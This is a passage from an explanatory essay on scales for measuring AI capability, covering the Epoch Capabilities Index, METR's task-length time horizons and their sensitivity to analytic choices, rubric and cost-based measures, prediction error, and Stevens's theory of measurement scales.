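Model 2 is one logit more able than Model 1. We could have seen this from Y alone, but the same steps would let us compare Model 2 with a model that had taken only X.

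An error in one score also affects the other estimates linked to it. If Model 1 had scored 90% on X, the estimates of its ability, Y's difficulty and Model 2's ability would all be 0.2 logits higher, even though Model 2 never took X. The effect is larger near the top of a benchmark. The difference between 98% and 99% on X is 0.7 logits, so a benchmark that a model has nearly mastered is a poor link.

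The example also assumes that both benchmarks have a slope of 1, where the slope is how sharply the score rises with ability. If Y had a slope of 2, each logit of ability would count double on Y, and Y's difficulty and Model 2's ability would both be 2.5. The three scores fit both versions equally well. To tell them apart, we need another model that has been tested on both benchmarks. For example, a model that scored 95% on X should score 50% on Y if Y's slope is 1 and about 73% if it is 2.

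### The Rosetta Stone method

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The authors worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Their equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b.
- α_b is the slope of the benchmark.
- σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped curve from the Rasch model. It turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

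A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Scores rise steeply with capability if the questions are all about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can answer most of them, and gradually if the questions range from easy to very hard. Ho and colleagues compare putting benchmarks on the same scale as models to giving chess puzzles Elo ratings.

They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. They left out models tested on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models connect few benchmarks. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the observed scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit did not use the models' release dates or the amount of computing that went into training them.

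As with pairwise ratings, the data did not determine the scale's zero or its unit. For example, halving every capability and difficulty while doubling the slopes changes no predicted score. Ho and colleagues fixed both using WinoGrande, a 2019 benchmark in which models work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. They set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, so each additional unit of capability multiplies a model's odds on WinoGrande by 2.7.

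The anchor is now a task, so no company can withdraw it by switching off a model. It can still become unreliable if its questions leak into training data. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit with other benchmarks as the anchor and found that the estimated capabilities changed very little.

On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. From 2023, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues included their sparser data on earlier models, the estimated rate fell to 0.42.

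Ho and colleagues also suggest interpreting scores by comparing them with the gap between two familiar models. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, but also warn that their estimates for older models are unreliable.

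The trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. Across 100 fits, each leaving out a random selection of benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers had inflated their models' scores by training for well-known tests. They compared recent benchmarks that leading developers report with recent ones that none of them report. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large.

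Ho and colleagues' estimates of benchmark difficulty are less reliable. Most models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, and the curve is almost flat at such scores. The researchers think the fit probably overstates how hard these benchmarks are.

Copies of tasks can also distort the scale. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any new answers. Suppose two benchmarks, one for coding and one for vision, both have difficulty 0 and slope 1. P scores 88% on coding and 50% on vision, and Q does the reverse, so they have equal ability. If the coding benchmark is split in two and the difficulties stay the same, P's ability becomes 1.1 and Q's 0.5. Nine extra rocks had a similar effect on paper and scissors. Both effects occur because the model doesn't fit the results exactly.

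### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the ECI, which uses the same equation but fits it differently. The Rosetta Stone fit produces one best value for each quantity, whereas the ECI uses Bayesian modelling, which starts from a wide range of possible values and calculates how probable each one is, given the scores.

1. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends reveal little about ability.
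2. It assumes that real scores scatter around the curve, by an amount that differs between benchmarks and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically miss by 5 percentage points in the middle of the range, they miss by about 2 points at 95%.
3. A program draws thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, in proportion to how probable they are.
4. Epoch stretches and shifts each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, is at 150.
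5. It reports each model's average over the draws, with a 90% interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

Step 4 applies the formula

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet),

where C is the capability on the unscaled fit. The Rosetta Stone estimates show how this works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81, OpenAI's o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so o3 was five-sixths of the way from one anchor to the other, which gives it an ECI of 146.7. One old unit was worth about 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year was about 13 points.

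The two anchors have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. The scores below come from a table that Epoch AI made with data from 1 September 2026. Epoch AI calculated the intervals by refitting the scale to 500 random resamples of the data.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
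| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| GPT-5 (anchor) | 150 | – |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (anchor) | 130 | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |

The first four models are within 1.4 points of each other and their intervals overlap almost completely, so the table is weak evidence about which is best but much stronger evidence that all four are ahead of GPT-5. The interval for o3, which is close to an anchor, is about 3 points wide, compared with about 6 for the newest models and 18 for LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023.

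The slopes make an ECI point different from an Elo point. Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

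A given Elo lead always means the same odds of winning, but the odds implied by an ECI gap depend on the benchmark. Ten more ECI points multiply a model's odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

### Scores that move

The ECI of an old model can change even if nobody tests it again. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a new model's results can change the estimated difficulty and slope of the benchmarks it was tested on, and therefore the scores of every other model tested on them. Three sets of scores that Epoch has published show how large this effect can be. The first covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks, the second added models from before 2023, and the third is the September 2026 table.

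| Model | First fit | With models from before 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.4 | 140.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 111.7 | 109.0 | 109.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 91.4 | 96.0 |

GPT-4, which is close to an anchor, hardly changed. LLaMA-7B fell by nearly 5 points and then recovered. Kimi K2 rose by almost 6 points, or about five months of progress at the current rate, although some of the rise may come from new results for Kimi K2 itself. The leading models' scores also change. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, each more than a point below its score in September.

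Fixing the scores of two models can't prevent such changes, and can even cause some of them. Suppose new data widen the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 10% but don't change any other model's estimated distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch still sets that gap at 20 points, so the other models' scores move closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. LLaMA-7B rises from 96 to 99, and Claude Fable 5 falls from 162.5 to 159.5. The further a model is from the two anchors, the more its score depends on how well Epoch has measured the gap between them.

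Anyone who quotes an ECI score should therefore give its date, and scores from different dates don't belong on the same graph. Comparing two models within one version of the index is safer. Epoch also says it may revisit its anchors as new models and benchmarks arrive.

### What Epoch claims for a ten-point gain

A score on the index means nothing by itself, and the scale has no maximum, but differences between scores are supposed to be meaningful. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" whether a model goes from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. Epoch is therefore claiming an interval scale, not a ratio scale.

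The equation guarantees that, on any given benchmark, a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds by the same factor wherever the model starts. On ARC-AGI, going from 140 to 150 should raise the score by 47 percentage points and going from 150 to 160 by 23, but each gain multiplies the odds by 8.2. Whether the two gains are equal progress depends on whether the S-shaped curve is the right one.

Some of Epoch's conclusions depend on the answer. Epoch found in its September 2026 analysis that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The best models without such training had improved by 6 points a year. The rate of progress more than doubled only if a point at 155 represents as much progress as a point at 128.

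Epoch also warns that other quantities may not rise linearly with the ECI. When it launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete.

### Checks against other scales

The evaluation organisation METR times people doing tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time, called the model's time horizon. METR's tasks were not among the 38 benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone paper, so its time horizons offer a partly independent check.

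Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and kept the rest to test it. They report an R² of 0.85, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Combining benchmarks therefore predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did.

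This is good evidence that the scale measures more than skill at particular tests, but it is weaker than a correlation of 0.85 would normally be, because both measures rise with time. Any two scores that put newer models above older ones will be correlated, even if they rank models released in the same month differently.

In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) provide a check from a separate dataset. They combined published results with some new runs to get 923,158 records of agents on 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks. They fitted the Rasch model to individual tasks, whereas the ECI uses only a model's average on each benchmark. For models tested with several scaffolds (the software that lets a model take actions), they kept only the most successful scaffold on each benchmark.

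For the 74 models on both scales, the rank correlation with the ECI was 0.84, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlations with Epoch's separate indices for programming and mathematics were 0.85 and 0.84, respectively. Letting the slopes vary between tasks barely changed the order of the models.

The agreement is encouraging, since the two groups used different methods and mostly different tests. However, at least six benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, appear in both Messier and the Rosetta Stone data, so the results are not fully independent. A rank correlation also compares only the order of the models, so it could be perfect even if the two scales disagreed about the size of every gap between models.

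Neither check shows that one number is enough for each model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

### What a task's difficulty depends on

Krsteski and colleagues' data show that a task's difficulty depends partly on how evaluators define success, but it should depend only on the task if tasks are to keep the scale fixed. In HarveyAI-Lab, one of their benchmarks, each piece of legal work has to pass many separate checks. Agents passed every check in only 0.17% of attempts, but they would have succeeded in 30% if passing half of the checks were enough.

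For an agent with these average results, the looser rule makes the benchmark about 5.5 logits (roughly 960 Elo points) easier, even though the work and the agent are the same. The ranking of the five agents tested hardly changed. An operator who uses a task as an anchor must therefore fix the pass mark as well as the task, just as someone who pins a model must fix its settings.

Difficulty is also hard to judge without agents. Krsteski and colleagues trained a program to predict it from descriptions of each task and its correct answer. Within benchmarks, the rank correlation between the predictions and the fitted difficulties was only 0.30. So far, the practical way to find out how hard a task is for AI systems is to have them attempt it. The pool of agents therefore affects the scale indirectly, because it determines what the scale's builders know about the tasks.

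### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic maintains its own version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary, the company introduced it in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organisations in 2026. Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and added its own private benchmarks. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, reports that the data set covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

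Most of the models therefore come from one source and most of the benchmarks from another, and few results connect the two. Errors in those few results shift all the internal benchmarks relative to the public ones. According to the companion page, this sparse overlap is why Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. A model could score 160 on one index and 155 on the other even if both scores represent the same level of capability.

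Anthropic can still use its index to compare models tested on the same internal benchmarks, because an error in the link to the public data would affect them all in much the same way. But to share a scale, two organisations would need to test many of the same models on both sets of benchmarks, even if they already use the same equation and the same name for their indexes.

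## The view that a unit can be borrowed from human work

The time a person takes to do a task is a measure of its difficulty that, unlike the difficulties in the ECI, can be known before any AI system is tested. If a bug takes a programmer two hours to fix, that figure stays the same no matter how many models attempt it later. Working time also has a true zero, which makes its ratios meaningful, so four hours is twice as long as two hours in any unit of time.

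The best-known measure of AI ability on this basis is METR's time horizon, usually the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model is expected to have a 50% chance of completing. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

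### How METR measures a time horizon

METR proposed the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and has since enlarged the set of tasks.

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.
2. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help.
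3. Each model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.

The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

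For example, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours. With a slope of 1, its odds of success are h/t, so it passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.5, its 80% horizon is only 15 minutes. The 50% and 80% horizons can therefore rank models differently. A model with a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 2 has an 80% horizon of an hour and a half, which is longer than the first model's one hour at a slope of 1.

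This is the item response equation from the previous section, with the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty. Because the difficulty comes from human times, the fit has to estimate only h and β, and METR can fit each model separately. Unlike on the ECI, a new model can't change an old model's horizon.

A model's estimated time horizon can change when the set of tasks changes. METR re-estimated several models' horizons when it moved from 170 tasks to 228 in a revision called Time Horizon 1.1.

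| Model | 50% horizon, 170 tasks | 50% horizon, 228 tasks | Confidence interval, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

GPT-5's horizon was 26 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 61 times on the new ones. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the change in tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to the new software it used to run the tests. Every new estimate in the table is within the old confidence interval, but the ratio between two models can be unstable even when the unit makes ratios meaningful.

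### The limit of the task suite

The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest task is one second long, and the longest is between 20 and 30 hours. METR reduces the weight of tasks in large families, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single task instead of 16 times. This partly corrects for near-copies, which distorted the ratings discussed in earlier sections.

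Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and tasks of this length matter most for the newest models. METR has measured human times for just five of these tasks and relies on somebody's estimate for the other 26.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR needs enough tasks on both sides of the point at which a model fails half the time to locate that point. GDPval has the same problem when scores approach 100%. Even the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

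In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, relying partly on The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR published revised measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new task suite has much longer tasks, so it should extend the range of measurement, but most of its human completion times are estimates. METR also added tasks that cannot be scored automatically. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough.

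### How far the analysis moves the number

In March 2026, METR examined how much its estimates depended on analytical choices. It had just corrected an error in which a penalty made every fitted curve too shallow. The correction had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR focused the study on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon.

| Analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
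|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min for Opus 4.6 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min for Opus 4.6 |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 h for Opus 4.6 |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correction for errors in human times | About 30% lower for leading models, possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% |

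In the third row, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls by three hours, to nine, even though its record is better. The model occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial. A steep curve would allow almost no failures on very short tasks, so these few failures make METR's curve shallow, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. A claim about day-long tasks therefore depends partly on how the model does at tasks of a few minutes.

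METR tried several curves that tolerate such failures, as well as methods that assume no particular curve. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across these methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The standard curve with a single slope for all models did best when METR tested the methods on task families left out of the fit. A single slope would also prevent the reversal in the earlier example, because the 80% horizon would be the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model.

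Opus 4.6's horizon is shorter when only private tasks are counted because of a handful of public problems. About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of its attempts at four of these five, compared with 0–50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems. If that is right, a few problems of a type that suits the model add nearly five hours to its horizon.

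The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. These errors probably make the top of the scale too high, because a task listed as the longest in the suite is more likely than most to have had an unusually slow person or an overestimate. To judge the effect, METR added random errors to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no errors. This produced the 30% reduction in the last row, which has a very wide range.

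METR concludes that changing the method within reason mostly keeps the estimates inside their confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these changes.

### Whose two hours?

The more fundamental objection is that a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for certain people. The people METR hired had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them an exceedingly small and biased sample. They also came to each task with little or no knowledge of the project. Somebody who had worked on the same code for years might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. If METR had hired only such people, the same model passing the same tasks would have a much shorter horizon.

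The rules for timing matter too. METR ignores failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking those attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So the horizon depends on a population of humans, though not on which AI systems are in the pool.

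METR accepts much of this. METR (2026) says that top engineers would be faster than its contractors and that different conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. It says consistency mattered most. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. METR deliberately uses self-contained tasks that require little context, which are fair to both the people and the AI agents because neither group knows the project.

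Consistency is a good reply if one population is faster than another by the same factor on every task. Suppose experts who know the code take half as long as METR's contractors on every task. Measured by the experts' times, every horizon would halve, but a model with four times another's horizon would still have four times its horizon. The choice of people would then affect only the unit, like the choice between miles and kilometres.

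The reply fails if the factor changes with the length of the task. Suppose experts take half as long on one-hour tasks but a tenth as long on sixteen-hour tasks, where knowing the project saves days of exploration. Two models with horizons of 1 and 16 hours on METR's scale would then have horizons of 0.5 and 1.6 hours on the experts' scale, so the second model's horizon would be about three times the first's instead of sixteen times. The blog post *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* raises this possibility and notes that the factor could also vary in the other direction. Settling the question would require timing people with and without context on the same tasks, at many lengths.

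A similar problem would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they would have if the people who did the easy tasks had done them. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data and has asked METR for the information. In the variations that could be tested, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10%, which suggests that growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves.

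Evidence from real workplaces shows how much the choice of people and tasks might matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents could complete 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. This would put the 50% horizon at two or three hours, compared with a working week on METR's new tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the investor Ramez Naam, compares 80% horizons. It puts them at about nine minutes on internal work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons extrapolated from METR's older results are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

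Naam takes this as proof that charts based on METR's data misrepresent real work. But the comparison changes both the people behind the time estimates and the kind of work, because METR's tasks are tidy and have clear criteria for success. Naam reports that the difference between general programmers and specialists could account for a factor of up to ten. METR never claimed that its horizons apply directly to ordinary jobs. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A horizon in hours is meaningful only with a description of the people and the tasks. Horizons also differ widely between domains, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explores.

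### Long work and hard work

Even with an agreed population, human time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI system. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time fully determined difficulty, GPT-5 would have succeeded about half the time on each task. OpenAI's data have the same pattern, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

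Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian replaced the assumption with a flexible curve, fitted using item response theory to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's horizons also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

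This correction makes the definition of difficulty depend on AI results again. A scale that follows Fithian's curve reflects what is hard for the 26 systems in the data, and a new kind of system might need a new curve. METR's scale doesn't depend on those systems, but it fits their results less well.

Unlike difficulty, human time also adds up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems take a person 1,000 hours, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. For METR, a long task, such as debugging a system where each repair reveals another fault, can't be split into independent pieces. Without this rule, people could make tasks longer by joining short ones together. But the rule also means that the true zero and ratios of human time don't automatically carry over to ability. A model with a four-hour horizon can do tasks that take people twice as long as those of a model with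 a two-hour horizon, but this doesn't show whether it is twice as able.

### Rubrics instead of a clock

The time a person needs for a task combines everything that makes it slow, such as obscure knowledge, difficult reasoning and the amount of work. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) separates these demands using 18 rubrics, each covering one kind, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rubric describes what a task requires at each level, from 0 (no demand of that kind) to 5 and above. A language model applies the rubrics to individual questions, so a chemistry problem might get a 4 for scientific knowledge and a 2 for reasoning.

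To measure an AI system's ability, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of one demand and find where the curve crosses 50%, as METR does with the time tasks take humans. Suppose a system correctly answers 90% of questions at level 2 for reasoning, 70% at level 3 and 30% at level 4. Its reasoning ability is then about 3.5. Repeating this for each rubric gives a profile of 18 abilities instead of a single rating.

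Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. They also trained a program to predict from a question's demand levels whether a given model would answer it correctly. It did better than programs that used the question's text, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks outside its training data. This strongly supports the rubrics, because levels that captured only the quirks of particular benchmarks wouldn't help with new ones.

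The levels don't depend on which AI systems take the test, and Zhou and colleagues say the scales do not saturate. If every model passes the hardest questions available, evaluators can add questions at higher levels without moving the zero. But being able to extend a scale doesn't make its levels evenly spaced. How much harder level 4 is than level 3 depends on the wording of the rubric. Somebody could split level 3 into two and call the old level 4 level 5, and the questions would stay in the same order. A good rubric therefore establishes the order of tasks on each demand, but treating its levels as equal steps needs separate evidence.

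### Money

Money is another unit with a true zero, and it lets evaluators add together the costs of human labour, computing and running an AI system. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR uses money to measure what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy below that budget and the person is the better buy above it.

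METR used the cost of human work as a unit for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had made 82 improvements, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR asked two leading contributors how long the improvements took, and had Claude Opus 4.6 make its own estimate. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Six AI models then started from an already fast version and could spend up to $10,000 a run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

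Suppose an agent gains 1% for its first $500 and nothing after that. A person needs $2,500 to match it, so its expenditure horizon is $2,500. If the going rate for programmers halved to $75 an hour, the horizon would fall to $1,250, although the agent's ability would not have changed. The expenditure horizon is the right measure for deciding whom to hire, but it depends on the price of labour as well as the agent's ability.

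Other sums of money are worse measures of ability. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. That increase doesn't mean the agents became 62% more able in a month. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. This is closer to a measure of the agents' value, but a team with plenty of spare computing power could give the same answer as one that valued the agents far more.

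### Prediction error

Evaluators can measure a language model's prediction error without using market prices or timing people. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, and its error on the piece that comes next is −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to that piece. A probability of 1/2 gives an error of one bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives an error of three. Evaluators add up the errors over a long text and divide by its length in bytes to compare models that cut text into pieces of different sizes.

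The result has a true zero, at perfect prediction, and its ratios are meaningful, since a model with half the error could compress the same text to half the size. The calculation uses no opponent, judge or human baseline, so among the units in this section it comes closest to a physical measurement.

But bits per byte measures how well a model predicts a particular text, and a different text can rank the models differently. No model can reach zero error, because none could foresee every word a person will write. Nobody knows how much of the error is unavoidable. Suppose a model improves from 1.00 to 0.95 bits per byte. If 0.5 bits are unavoidable, it has removed a tenth of the avoidable error, but if 0.9 bits are unavoidable, it has removed half. The error also doesn't track usefulness closely. Training an assistant to give good answers can make it worse at predicting ordinary web pages,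 and its error on a web page doesn't depend on whether it can use tools or work on a problem for a week.

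## The view that capability scores give an order at most

Hours, dollars and bits all have a true zero, but nobody has shown that ability rises in proportion to any of them. A more sceptical view is that ability may have no unit. On this view, scores can put two systems in the right order of ability, but the size of the gap between the scores need not correspond to anything. The argument comes from measurement theory, which studies what must be true of things for numbers to represent them. Psychologists have debated it since the 1930s.

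### Permissible transformations

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensations. Its 19 members debated for seven years without agreeing, mainly because they meant different things by "measurement". Their test case was a loudness scale devised by the psychologist S. S. Stevens and a colleague. In response, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement very broadly as giving things numbers according to a rule. He then sorted scales by their permissible transformations, the changes one can make to the numbers without losing the information they carry.

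- On an ordinal scale, any change that keeps the order is permissible, including squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals.
- On an interval scale, one may only multiply by a positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.
- On a ratio scale, one may only multiply, as in converting inches to centimetres.

A conclusion about ability should remain true under any transformation the scale permits. If scores are only ordinal, this includes any transformation that preserves their order, such as taking square roots. Suppose one laboratory's two models score 1 and 9, and another's score 4 and 5. The first laboratory has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. After taking square roots, the second has the higher average, 2.12 against 2, although the order of the models is unchanged. Medians are safer, because the middle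 model of three stays in the middle under any order-preserving transformation.

Stevens thought most psychological scales were ordinal, including those for intelligence, which he said were meant to approximate interval scales. Strictly, nobody should average ordinal scores. Stevens didn't want to ban averaging them, since it often gave useful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions.

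Narens (1981) points out that anyone who assumes a type of scale is implicitly making empirical assumptions about the thing being measured. Epoch AI can choose to set two models' scores to 130 and 150, but that choice doesn't make the steps between those scores equal amounts of ability.

### Football numbers

Lord (1953) replied to this kind of rule with a story in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A retired professor sells cloth numbers for football shirts from a machine. The numbers only tell players apart, so averaging them should be meaningless. Then the first-year team complains that its 1,600 numbers are too low. The professor protests that football numbers can't be multiplied, but a statistician answers that the arithmetic works the same whatever the numbers stand for. The statistician calculates that the machine's whole stock has an average of 54.3 and a standard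 deviation of 16, while the team's numbers average 50.3. The average of 1,600 random draws should typically be within about 0.4 of the stock's average, so a shortfall of 4 is far too large to be bad luck, and somebody must have tampered with the machine.

Opponents of Stevens's rules have cited the story ever since. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, argue that it doesn't refute him, because the statistician's conclusion is about the machine, not the players. The numbers only label the players, but their average measures, on an interval scale, how far the machine is biased towards low numbers. Stevens's rules therefore permit the calculation for the question the statistician answered.

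The same distinction applies to AI scores. A statistical test can validly show that one laboratory's models have a higher average score than another's and that chance doesn't explain the difference. Whether its models are more able on average is a separate question, and replacing the scores with their square roots reversed the answer in the example above. Such reversals may be uncommon in practice. Zand Scholten and Borsboom mention critics who argue that the forbidden statistics usually agree with the permitted ones.

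### Earning an interval scale

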